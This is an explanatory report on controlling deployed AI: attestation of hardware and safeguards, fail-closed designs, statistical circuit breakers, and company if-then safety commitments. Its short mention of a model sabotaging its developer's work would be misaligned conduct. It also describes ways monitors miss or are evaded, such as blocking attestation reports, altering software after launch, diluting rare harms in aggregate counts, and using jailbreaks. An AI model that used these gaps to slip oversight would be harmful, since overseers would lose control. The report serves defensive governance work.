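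An expired license can limit a chip without shutting it down completely. Ansari describes a proposal for chips to fall back to 1% of their normal performance, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the license permits a set amount of computation. Governments could halt large AI projects by declining to renew it, even after the chips are in use.

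Any such scheme depends heavily on the authority's signing keys. Petrie notes that the chips would never work again if someone destroyed every copy of the keys, and that a thief with a copy could issue unlimited licenses. The design therefore calls for backups in several places and for several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the keys.

Checks that a provider runs on its own service are much closer to ready than locks on chips that someone else holds. Ansari rates account suspension and usage records as deployable now, and identity checks and software-based location checks as possible in the near term. Off-switches in chips still need research, as does attestation that could withstand a government with physical access to the hardware. Ansari expects chip-based enforcement to take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Barnett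 and colleagues likewise found no technical obstacle to limiting a model to selected users, but judged that controls built into hardware lack working prototypes.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), developers have already built a limited version of certificates that show which model produced an output, but tamper-proof chips that refuse forbidden work face major technical challenges. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper resistance, the privacy of chip owners, cost and lead time among the open problems.

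*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility of adding licenses to existing chips through firmware updates, which may be quicker, with renewals delivered on a physical drive if the chip is offline. Attestation can also now cover work spread over several AI chips. Asad and Grunseid's tests used eight at once, although Ansari still described this as a limit in April 2026.

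### What a pass proves

A passed attestation shows that genuine hardware with known firmware started particular software. If further layers measured the weights and safeguards, it also shows that the approved ones loaded. It doesn't show that the model behaves well, because a model with a dangerous flaw will pass every time if its fingerprint is on the approved list.

A passed attestation doesn't rule out an intrusion after launch, as Asad and colleagues point out. Even checking every minute doesn't help if each report repeats the measurement taken at launch. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a matching measurement indicates good code, even at launch, only if people can trace it to source code that somebody has audited and that builds into the same program every time.

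In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested attestation on a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's answers. They wanted users to be able to catch developers who advertise a guardrail but skip it or set it up wrongly. Their system attaches a signed report to each answer as proof that a particular guardrail ran. The check detected a changed line in the guardrail's code in all ten trials, and it detected all 200 attempts to alter either the report or the answer. Producing a report took about a tenth of a second.

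The guardrails themselves were much less reliable. Llama Guard 3, for example, detected only 54% of the unsafe content in a collection of chats. A user could therefore have perfect proof that the guardrail ran, even though it missed nearly half of that content. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising this kind of proof as evidence of safety.

Researchers with physical access to hardware have also forged attestations. *Crossroads* (2026), a design for blockchain software, uses attested hardware only as an optional extra defense. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that the protected environments aren't designed to resist a physical attacker, so anyone relying on them has to assess the machine's location separately. A passed attestation is better evidence when the machine is in a guarded data center than when it is in a customer's office.

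### False failures

A server with nothing wrong with it can also fail attestation. Any update to the measured software changes the measurement, so if a team installs one before adding the new measurement to the reference values, every updated server fails the check. Even rebuilding the same source code can change the measurement if the build includes a timestamp or picks up a newer version of a component. AMD also needs time to issue certificates for new firmware, and until then its processors can keep signing with the old version's key. A verifier that requires the newest version would reject them.

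Refusing a single server can be worthwhile even if almost all failures have innocent causes. Suppose one failed check in 200 comes from a server that someone has tampered with. By the withdrawal inequality, refusal is justified if running a tampered server would do more than 199 times as much harm as leaving a sound one idle. That is plausible when hundreds of other servers can take over the work, but much less so when the whole fleet fails at once, because users then lose the service. A fleet that fails right after an update probably hasn't been attacked, although the update may have removed something important.

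Providers can avoid many false failures by approving the new measurement before an update begins and removing the old one only after every server has been updated. AMD's hardware also lets a verifier accept any software that an authorized team has signed, so nobody has to keep a list of exact measurements. But the verifier will then accept a faulty version if the team signs it.

### Fail-closed and fail-open designs

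Birkholz and colleagues list three ways attestation can fail. The evidence may not satisfy the verifier's policy, the result may not satisfy the relying party's policy, or the verifier may be unreachable, in which case the check produces no answer. All three lead to refusal, because in their architecture a machine doesn't count as compliant until a valid result shows that it is. This is a fail-closed design, as opposed to a fail-open one, which would let the server carry on.

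An unreachable verifier is weaker evidence of danger than a wrong measurement. A provider might therefore refuse a server immediately when its measurement is wrong but allow a few minutes' grace when the verifier doesn't answer. Birkholz and colleagues describe one way to do this, the "passport model", in which the server receives a signed result that it can present more than once. A passport that lasts 15 minutes will survive a short outage, but it may remain valid for several minutes after the server stops qualifying. In the "background-check model", the relying party sends the server's evidence to the verifier, which avoids stale results but makes an outage more disruptive.

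Any grace period for a missing report should be short, because an attacker may be blocking the report. Asad and colleagues note that whoever controls the host machine can stop a server from delivering it. Under a fail-open rule, an attacker could escape the check this way. A fail-closed rule would stop the server instead, so blocking the report could interrupt the service but would not let a saboteur run altered software with the provider's permission.

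A fail-closed rule suits a model that could help someone design a pathogen. But if a hospital's transcription service has no fallback, running it unverified for an hour may do less harm than shutting it down for that hour. Birkholz and colleagues also mention giving an unverified system reduced access. For example, the hospital's server could keep transcribing but lose permission to change patient records.

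### Example: an update removes the safety classifier

Suppose a company runs a hosted model on 400 servers. Each server also runs a safety classifier, a smaller model that screens answers and blocks unsafe ones. A key service releases the decryption key only to servers that have both the approved weights and the approved classifier. The company installs a speed update, starting with 20 servers, but a mistake in the build script leaves the classifier out of the update.

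The 20 servers restart, and each sends a signed report that includes a fresh nonce. The signatures are valid and the encrypted weights match, but the entry for the classifier is missing. The key service does not release the key, logs the mismatch and alerts the staff. The other 380 servers take over the 5% of traffic that the 20 would have handled. No user receives an unscreened answer, and nobody has to judge how much the missing classifier matters.

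Under a fail-open rule, the 20 servers would have kept answering until somebody acted on the alert. If the service handles a million requests an hour, they would have given 50,000 unscreened answers an hour. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, which makes 50 unsafe answers an hour, and the classifier catches 54% of them, like the guardrail that Jin and colleagues tested. The fail-closed rule then protects users from 27 unsafe answers an hour. The other 23 would have reached them even with the classifier in place.

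If the company had updated all 400 servers at once, the refusal would have taken the whole service down until staff restored the previous version. If its build system had automatically approved the measurement of every new version, the faulty version would have passed the check. And if the update had removed the classifier from running servers without restarting them, a check of the launch measurement would have found nothing wrong.

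To bring the 20 servers back, the company rebuilds the update with the classifier included, and someone outside the build team approves the new measurement. The servers must then pass attestation again. Before customer traffic returns, the company also sends the servers a set of known unsafe requests and confirms that the classifier blocks the answers, because passing attestation shows only that the classifier has loaded.

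## Circuit breakers that act on monitored behavior

A model can pass attestation, with its classifier loaded, and still behave badly. To find that out, a provider has to watch what the model does once people are using it. A circuit breaker is an automatic stop that acts when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. For example, software might count the answers that a classifier marks as unsafe and close the service if there are more than 20 in an hour. The 3% complaint limit in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario is a circuit breaker too. (Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, use the term for something else, a training technique that disrupts a model's internal representations when it begins to produce harmful text.)

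### Closed, open and half-open

Software engineers borrowed the circuit breaker from electrical wiring for use in programs that depend on others that may fail. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for cloud developers, describes three states. "Closed" means the circuit is working, as it does in wiring.

| State | What happens to requests | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | They reach the service | Failures exceed the limit within a time window |
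| Open | They fail at once or get a default answer | A timer runs out |
| Half-open | A few reach the service as a trial | A run of successes closes the breaker, or one failure reopens it |

The failure count resets at regular intervals so that occasional failures over a long period don't trip the breaker. But if the limit is 20 an hour and the count resets on the hour, 20 failures just before the reset and 20 just after it won't trip the breaker either. A rolling window, which always covers the last 60 minutes, would count all 40 and trip it.

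In a software library that Microsoft documents, the break lasts five seconds by default before a trial. The guide suggests starting with a few seconds and moving to minutes if the fault persists. Too long a break keeps a repaired service offline, and one that is too short makes the service flip on and off. An administrator can also open or close the breaker by hand.

These timings suit dropped connections and overloaded servers, which often recover without help. A model's tendency to give dangerous answers won't go away on its own, so a provider needs to change something before the trial, for example by replacing the model with an earlier version. The trial should begin with test prompts rather than real users.

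Failures are also easier to detect in ordinary software, where a crashed server returns an error code. A harmful answer comes with no such signal, so the breaker needs a classifier, user complaints or some other detector, and the detector's mistakes affect the failure count.

Microsoft mentions that machine learning can adjust a circuit breaker's limit to recent traffic. In its example of an overloaded database, the software excludes long outages from what it learns and then sends the next alert only at a higher error rate, which spares staff some needless alerts. If the errors were unsafe answers, users would receive more of them before staff were alerted, and the limit would no longer be fixed in advance by people.

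### Setting the limit with a sequential test

Somebody has to decide why a limit on unsafe answers should be 20 an hour and not 10 or 50. Statisticians treat this as a problem of detecting change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor as a running statistic with a limit chosen to control false alarms. Within that constraint, the aim is to detect a real change as soon as possible. The change can come from the model itself, users' prompts, the documents or tools the model relies on, or its refusal policy.

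Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the sequential probability ratio test, which fits the problem. The tester updates the evidence after each observation and stops as soon as it is strong enough, rather than waiting for a fixed number of observations.

Suppose a healthy system breaks a rule in 1 of every 10,000 sessions and a faulty one in 5 of every 10,000. Call these rates p₀ and p₁. The provider accepts a 0.1% chance of a false alarm (α) and a 10% chance of missing a fault (β). After n sessions with s violations, the evidence for a fault is

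L = s × ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − s) × ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

Each violation adds 1.61 to L, and each clean session subtracts about 0.0004. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives Wald's two limits for rare events of this kind:

alarm when L ≥ ln[(1 − β)/α] = ln 900 = 6.80

all-clear when L ≤ ln[β/(1 − α)] = −2.30

Four violations can't trigger an alarm, because together they add only 6.44. Five are enough if they occur within about the first 3,100 sessions. With no violations, the test ends with an all-clear after about 5,750 sessions.

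The expected length of the test is the average evidence at the end divided by the average evidence gained per session. *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations* (2012) uses this relation, which is due to Wald, and notes that people often approximate the evidence at the end by the limits themselves. For a faulty system, this gives

(0.9 × 6.80 − 0.1 × 2.30) / 0.0004048 ≈ 14,600 sessions

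This estimates the average time to a decision, which will be an alarm nine times out of ten. The true average is somewhat longer because the last violation usually takes L past the limit. For a healthy system, the average time to a decision is about 9,600 sessions.

A test with a fixed number of sessions would need about 28,400 of them to achieve the same error rates, and would raise an alarm at 10 violations. *Sequential Hypothesis Test with Online Usage-Constrained Sensor Selection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2016) attributes the wide use of sequential tests to this kind of reduction in sample size. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test between two such violation rates, with error rates at least as low, needs fewer observations on average.

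A deployed model needs monitoring for as long as it runs, so the provider has to start a new test after every all-clear. With a million sessions a day, a healthy system would go through about 100 tests a day, and if each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, there would be one roughly every ten days. A faulty system would run for an average of about 21 minutes before a decision. The provider could reduce false alarms to one a year by raising the alarm limit from 6.80 to about 10.4. Because sessions arrive so quickly at this level of use, the average time to a decision for a faulty system would rise only to 33 minutes.

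Some newer methods avoid restarts. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes an alarm for AI agents that keeps one running score for the whole deployment and sets the limit at 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm. The provider can then check the score as often as it likes, for instance after every tool call. But without restarts, the alarm can be slow to catch a fault that begins late. If the score were the likelihood ratio from the example, 100,000 healthy sessions would push L down to about −24, and a fault that began then would take some 76,000 sessions to bring L back up to the alarm limit.

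The formula's error rates assume, among other things, that sessions are independent. When a jailbreak spreads online, many users may try it within minutes, and 30 violations from one jailbreak are weaker evidence of a general fault than 30 unrelated ones. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026), a study of online experiments, found that such a test's actual error rates differ from the ones people set. In one set of simulations, the false-alarm rate had to be set to 7.7% to get an actual rate of 5%. The paper recommends that operators adjust the settings to their own data and publish the error rates they measure.

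The same arithmetic applies to a trial restart. A system with 5 violations per 10,000 sessions has a 95% chance of completing 100 trial sessions without one. If the provider extends the trial to 4,600 sessions, the faulty system has only a 10% chance of passing, but a healthy one has a 37% chance of failing. Microsoft's rule that one failure reopens the breaker works for a server that is either up or down. Because healthy and faulty models can both have low violation rates, the provider would do better to run the sequential test again.

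### Harms that the count misses

Suppose the same model also gives someone usable help with a pathogen once in every 2 million sessions, which is every other day at a million sessions a day. This raises the violation rate from 1 to 1.005 per 10,000 sessions, a change too small for any test of this kind to detect. Each of these violations raises L by 1.61, the same as a rude answer does, and about 4,000 clean sessions cancel the increase in less than six minutes.

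The provider can instead count such harms separately and stop the service after the first one. Microsoft's guide describes an equivalent, "accelerated circuit breaking", for a single failure informative enough to justify an immediate stop. But this doesn't prevent the first harm, and the detector needs an extremely low false-positive rate. If it wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless sessions, the service will stop ten times a day, or about 20 times for each real case. At that rate, somebody would soon insist on reviewing each flag before the service stops, which would make the trigger judgment-based.

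A clean record is weak evidence here too. The provider needs about 6 million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the harm even once, so a week of testing with a few thousand prompts would almost certainly miss it. Access constraints and safeguards have to prevent harms like this.

Faults that affect few people can go undetected in a similar way. If a fault raises the violation rate from 1 to 5 per 10,000 only for speakers of one language, who account for 2% of sessions, the overall rate is 1.08 per 10,000 and L will usually drift toward an all-clear. L drifts that way at any overall rate below about 2.5 per 10,000, so the model's violations could double and the breaker would usually not trip.

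Microsoft warns against using a single breaker for several independent parts of a service, largely for this reason. A separate breaker for the affected language would work, but it would need about 14,600 sessions in that language, which take more than 17 hours to accumulate. Adding breakers for every language, country and customer also raises the chance of a false alarm.

### Automatic stops and rollbacks in AI services

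If an update introduced a fault, a breaker can roll the service back to the previous version. Most users will still be on that version if the company released the update gradually, as in the example of the missing classifier.

Suppose 5% of the million daily sessions go to an updated model that has the fault in the example. The test then takes about seven hours instead of 21 minutes. About seven violations occur before the decision in both cases, because the test needs the same number of sessions. The gradual release helps when the classifier's results arrive late. If they take an hour to reach the breaker, a full release produces about 21 further violations in that hour and a 5% release produces one.

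A rollback needs an earlier version that still works and is safe. It can't undo emails or payments an agent has already sent, so for agents it makes more sense to check each step as it happens. In the *ToolChain-CRC* design, an alarm can stop the agent, hand the task to a person, or make the agent look up its information again before answering.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka et al., 2025) tested a breaker that works within a single task. A second model scores the agent's progress after each step, and software compares how likely those scores are in failing and in successful runs. The method kept false alarms at or below the chosen rate on every dataset. A simpler version, with a limit taken directly from theory, did so on medical questions but not on mathematics or multi-step questions, probably because the software could only estimate the likelihoods.

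According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), an alarm whose limit is set from past runs can catch more failures than one with a strict mathematical guarantee, but an unlucky sample may produce too many false alarms.

Automatic stops can also limit damage from an attacker who has gained access to an agent's inputs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) found that a live monitor that could permanently revoke an agent's permission cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, though the agent also carried out fewer tasks.

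These results come from test environments. Operators publish much less about how often automatic stops trigger in live AI services and how often those stops are justified. Microsoft's guidance for its cloud customers shows how an operator divides the work between automatic systems and staff. When a database becomes overloaded, the breaker trips at the first refusal and the application serves stored answers, but the company's staff must approve any increase in capacity.

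### The record of stock-market halts

Stock exchanges have a much longer public record. US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, unless it reaches that level after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. A computer checks the index every second.

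Exchanges and trading firms recounted in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) that it took several attempts to arrive at those numbers. The first limits were falls of 250 and 400 points, or 12% and 19% in 1988. Share prices then rose so much that by October 1997 even a higher limit of 350 points was a fall of only 4.5%. The breaker tripped, trading resumed, and within half an hour a second limit closed the market for the day.

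Staff at the SEC, the US markets regulator, found that the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945 and saw little sign that a halt had been necessary. The exchanges raised the limits to 10%, 20% and 30%. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt, and the exchanges then lowered the limits.

The current version first tripped in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The index crossed the 7% limit on March 9, 12, 16 and 18. On March 16, it did so one second after the market opened. Trading stopped promptly in more than 9,000 securities. Prices became less erratic after each halt, and the MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, also judged them effective.

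Both groups represent the businesses that run the breakers, and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without a halt. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, by contrast, saw no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning as it neared the limit and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

### The rush toward the limit

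A breaker can also make the fall worse. Suppose the index is down 6.5% and an investor may need to sell within the next 15 minutes. A halt at 7% would prevent that, so they sell now. That pushes the index closer to 7%, which gives other investors more reason to sell. Economists call this the "magnet effect".

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a breaker. With the breaker, prices became much more volatile near the limit, and a halt became more likely. The paper also examines trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the limit, volatility and trading rose and further falls became more likely, as the model predicted. But falling markets are often volatile even without a breaker, so it is hard to tell from the trades alone how much the limit contributed.

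The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On March 11, 2020, the index fell 6.07% before turning back. On the four days with halts, it fell further after trading resumed but never reached 13%. This evidence covers five days and concerns where prices ended up, while Chen and colleagues measured how traders behaved as prices moved. The two findings are compatible because traders could rush to sell near a limit even on days when the market never reaches it.

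China's experience was worse. At the start of 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main index moved 5% and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. The index hit both limits on January 4, the first trading day. On January 7 the market closed after only 13 minutes of trading, and the authorities suspended the breaker that evening, as Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reported.

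The limits were tight for such a volatile market. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, noted that the limits would have halted trading 20 times in the previous summer. They were also close together, so after the first halt ended, a further 2% move would stop trading until the next day. The MWCB Working Group's account of the 1997 halts in New York mentions the same problem.

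A spokesman for the Chinese regulator said that the country's stock market circuit breaker hadn't been the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets*. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a later study, found that the halts made the market slower to settle on a price and more volatile. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reported that one measure of the rush toward the limit rose sixfold when the index was within 3% of it, but only in a small group of stocks.

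South Korea has kept its breaker despite frequent use. The limits are falls of 8%, 15% and 20%. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes a halt in July that began after the index had stayed more than 8% down for over a minute. The delay prevents a momentary dip from causing a halt. By November 6 the exchange had activated a breaker ten times in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The US breaker tripped on five days between 1988 and the end of March 2020.

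### What carries over to AI

Chen advises regulators to set a limit relative to how much the market normally moves, and this applies directly to AI. A provider that copies another company's 3% complaint limit may get constant false alarms or no alarms at all. The limit should also be a rate. A cap of 50 unsafe answers a day becomes stricter as the service gains users, much as the 350-point trigger in the 1997 halts had become stricter as share prices rose.

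Connected systems have to stop at the same time. On four days in March 2020, the main futures exchange halted trading manually, after a phone call, about a minute later than the stock exchanges. Traders exchanged a total of about 4,400 contracts during those delays. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts. Similarly, a model that several cloud companies resell could remain available through one of them after its developer had stopped it elsewhere.

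Exchanges practice for trading halts. Under a rule proposed to the SEC in 2022, an exchange would take part in every industry-wide test of the circuit breakers and help write a report after any halt. AI companies that share a model could run similar drills.

The magnet effect applies only in part to AI systems. It arises in markets because traders watch the index and act before the halt, but there is no reason to expect a model's violation rate to rise just because a limit is near. However, customers who expect a shutdown may rush to submit work, and a breaker that measures traffic or spending would then trip sooner. People who want the service offline could also trip a breaker on purpose.

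Markets also differ from AI services in how they recover. A trading halt gives investors time to gather information and change their minds, which may settle prices, so an exchange can reopen after 15 minutes without repairing anything. An AI model that comes back unchanged will still have the same flaw.

Finally, although an exchange knows the index exactly, a fall in the index is only a proxy for a malfunctioning market. Chen would rather regulators looked for direct evidence of disorderly trading. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical study, found that tying a halt to volatility instead of price weakens the tendency of prices to move toward the limit. For an AI provider, getting more direct evidence than a complaint rate would usually mean having people check a sample of the answers.

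## If-then safety commitments once a model is in use

A circuit breaker can't prevent the first case in which a model helps someone make a pathogen, so the developer needs strong safeguards before its model is capable of that. An if-then commitment is a promise to have them in place by then. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". Capability X is the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model.

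Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### A commitment about weapons advice

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still would use it for an attack, but a capable model could offer it to anyone. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky imagines this person with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant experience.

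The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that can't meet both requirements shouldn't deploy the model or even store it.

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can accept the same if-then commitment. Those who expect a dangerous ability next year can expect safeguards by then, and those who think it will never appear can expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

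Later that year, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky proposed five criteria for a good threshold. The ability should create a plausible risk that society doesn't already face, and it should be one that models might acquire fairly soon. The potential damage should be very high, with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. Fraud might not qualify, because banks could respond to the first cases by using similar AI to detect it.

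The description should also be precise enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test a company could run in practice. For example, testers could check whether the model can guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon.

The last criterion is that the safeguards should be difficult to build, since a developer can adopt easy ones right away. But if a developer discovers that a model already in use has crossed the threshold, it can't build these safeguards quickly, so it has to remove the model, perhaps for months, or keep running it without adequate protection.

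### What the commitments require after release

Companies have written their commitments mostly as conditions for releasing a model. But a released model can still turn out to be over a threshold. Users may find better prompts or connect the model to new tools, and the company may let customers fine-tune it. A new jailbreak can also give people access to a known ability that the safeguards used to keep from them.

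OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each type of danger. In biology, a model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

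OpenAI's framework applies to new or updated deployments, which include opening an existing model to fine-tuning. It is less clear about what happens when a model stays the same but people get better at using it. OpenAI expects this to happen, so it treats every test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If there is reasonable evidence that safeguards aren't working as expected, OpenAI will check the evidence and "review the sufficiency of our safeguards". The review could end in withdrawal, but OpenAI hasn't committed to that.

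OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, though OpenAI (2026) described its older framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to act if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting a model's risk. For models covered by the EU AI Act, the company will then reassess the risk and update its published report as appropriate. Staff can also act to contain a safety incident, but no particular finding obliges them to withdraw a model.

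Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its protections, such as classifiers and defenses against theft. It recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that such people won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it.

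Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide what to do about deployment. They could withdraw a model, but they aren't required to, whatever the report finds.

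| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Must the company withdraw a model in use?** | No, but it would "strongly consider" a pause | No specific rule; failing safeguards lead to a review |
| **Who decides?** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
| **How fast?** | No deadline for withdrawal | No deadline, but staff can request an urgent review |
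| **Do rivals matter?** | Yes, the firmest promises to delay depend on what rivals have done | Yes, OpenAI may relax safeguards on certain conditions |

Google DeepMind also left itself a choice in its 2024 framework, which Karnofsky quotes. If a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The company could therefore continue with extra precautions instead of pausing, and "further deployment" might refer only to new customers. By then sixteen companies had also pledged to develop and deploy models further only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. That pledge also leaves open what happens to existing users.

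Under Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, if a model in use turned out to have abilities that earlier tests had failed to bring out, the company would first stop offering it to new customers, which the EU calls a withdrawal. It would take the model away from existing customers, which the EU calls a recall, only as a last resort.

This was a reasonable order if the tests gave enough warning. Anthropic wanted its tests to leave a sixfold margin of scale, so that a model that failed one would probably still be some way from the dangerous level. But in October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its techniques couldn't confidently predict it. A model whose abilities everyone has underestimated may already have reached the dangerous level.

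Customers may have built products on a model that is in use, so withdrawing it does more harm than delaying its release would have done. By the withdrawal inequality, a company should want stronger evidence to remove a model than to delay one. It could set a higher threshold for removal, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has done so.

### The case of Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its framework to Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. Under the framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. After preliminary tests, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time".

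Before it knew for certain whether Astra met the threshold, OpenAI expanded its safety testing, slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, 25 days after that report, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

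The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. While the finding on Astra was uncertain, OpenAI slowed development rather than halting it. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite was under way on August 18, two weeks before the finding.

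OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the tighter precautions to the early evidence about Astra and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face. The new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead, according to Constantin.

Astra is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does, even when the change has some drawbacks for the company and it isn't yet sure that a model has crossed the threshold. But the restrictions applied to an unreleased model and to OpenAI's own activities, so they don't show whether OpenAI would take a model away from paying customers on the same evidence.

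### When a rival has the same ability

An if-then commitment can put a careful company at a disadvantage. Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause", which would let a company stop complying if a developer without such commitments was close to building a more capable model.

OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to a rival only if it can rigorously confirm that the rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. If every developer followed this rule, safeguards could still fall almost to the level of the least careful company's.

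Anthropic went further in February 2026 and made its main commitments depend on what competitors do. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It noted that this hadn't yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The firmest commitments in Anthropic's policy concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match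 or exceed their overall safety and delay until it can. If some competitors are close and at least one is careless, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic.

Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to tell which of these cases it is in and will have to use its best judgment. If a comparison with other developers plays a major role in its decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

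The argument from competition is stronger for some dangers than for others. If people who want help with a weapon can switch to an equally capable rival, withdrawing one model prevents less harm, as with open-weight models. But a rival's release doesn't reduce the chance that a company's model will sabotage that company's work. If the company relaxes its safeguards against sabotage because a competitor did, it adds a second danger to the one the competitor created.

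A shared rule would avoid some of these difficulties. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a post in which OpenAI called for common thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that this had hurt its competitive position. It did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it.

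### Why a fixed threshold still calls for judgment

Testers cannot directly measure whether a model has crossed the threshold in Karnofsky's example, although the threshold includes a percentage and so looks like a bright line. They would have to tell two groups of ordinary people to make and release a weapon, give only one group the model, and compare the groups' success. Because nobody can run that experiment, testers need substitutes for it.

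Karnofsky describes several substitutes for testing the danger directly. Volunteers could attempt laboratory tasks that are as hard as the real ones but use a harmless microbe. Researchers could have a human expert advise volunteers in place of the AI, note where the volunteers most need help, and then check whether a model can answer the same questions. The cheapest and most common approach is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Each substitute is more practical than the last but less informative about the danger.

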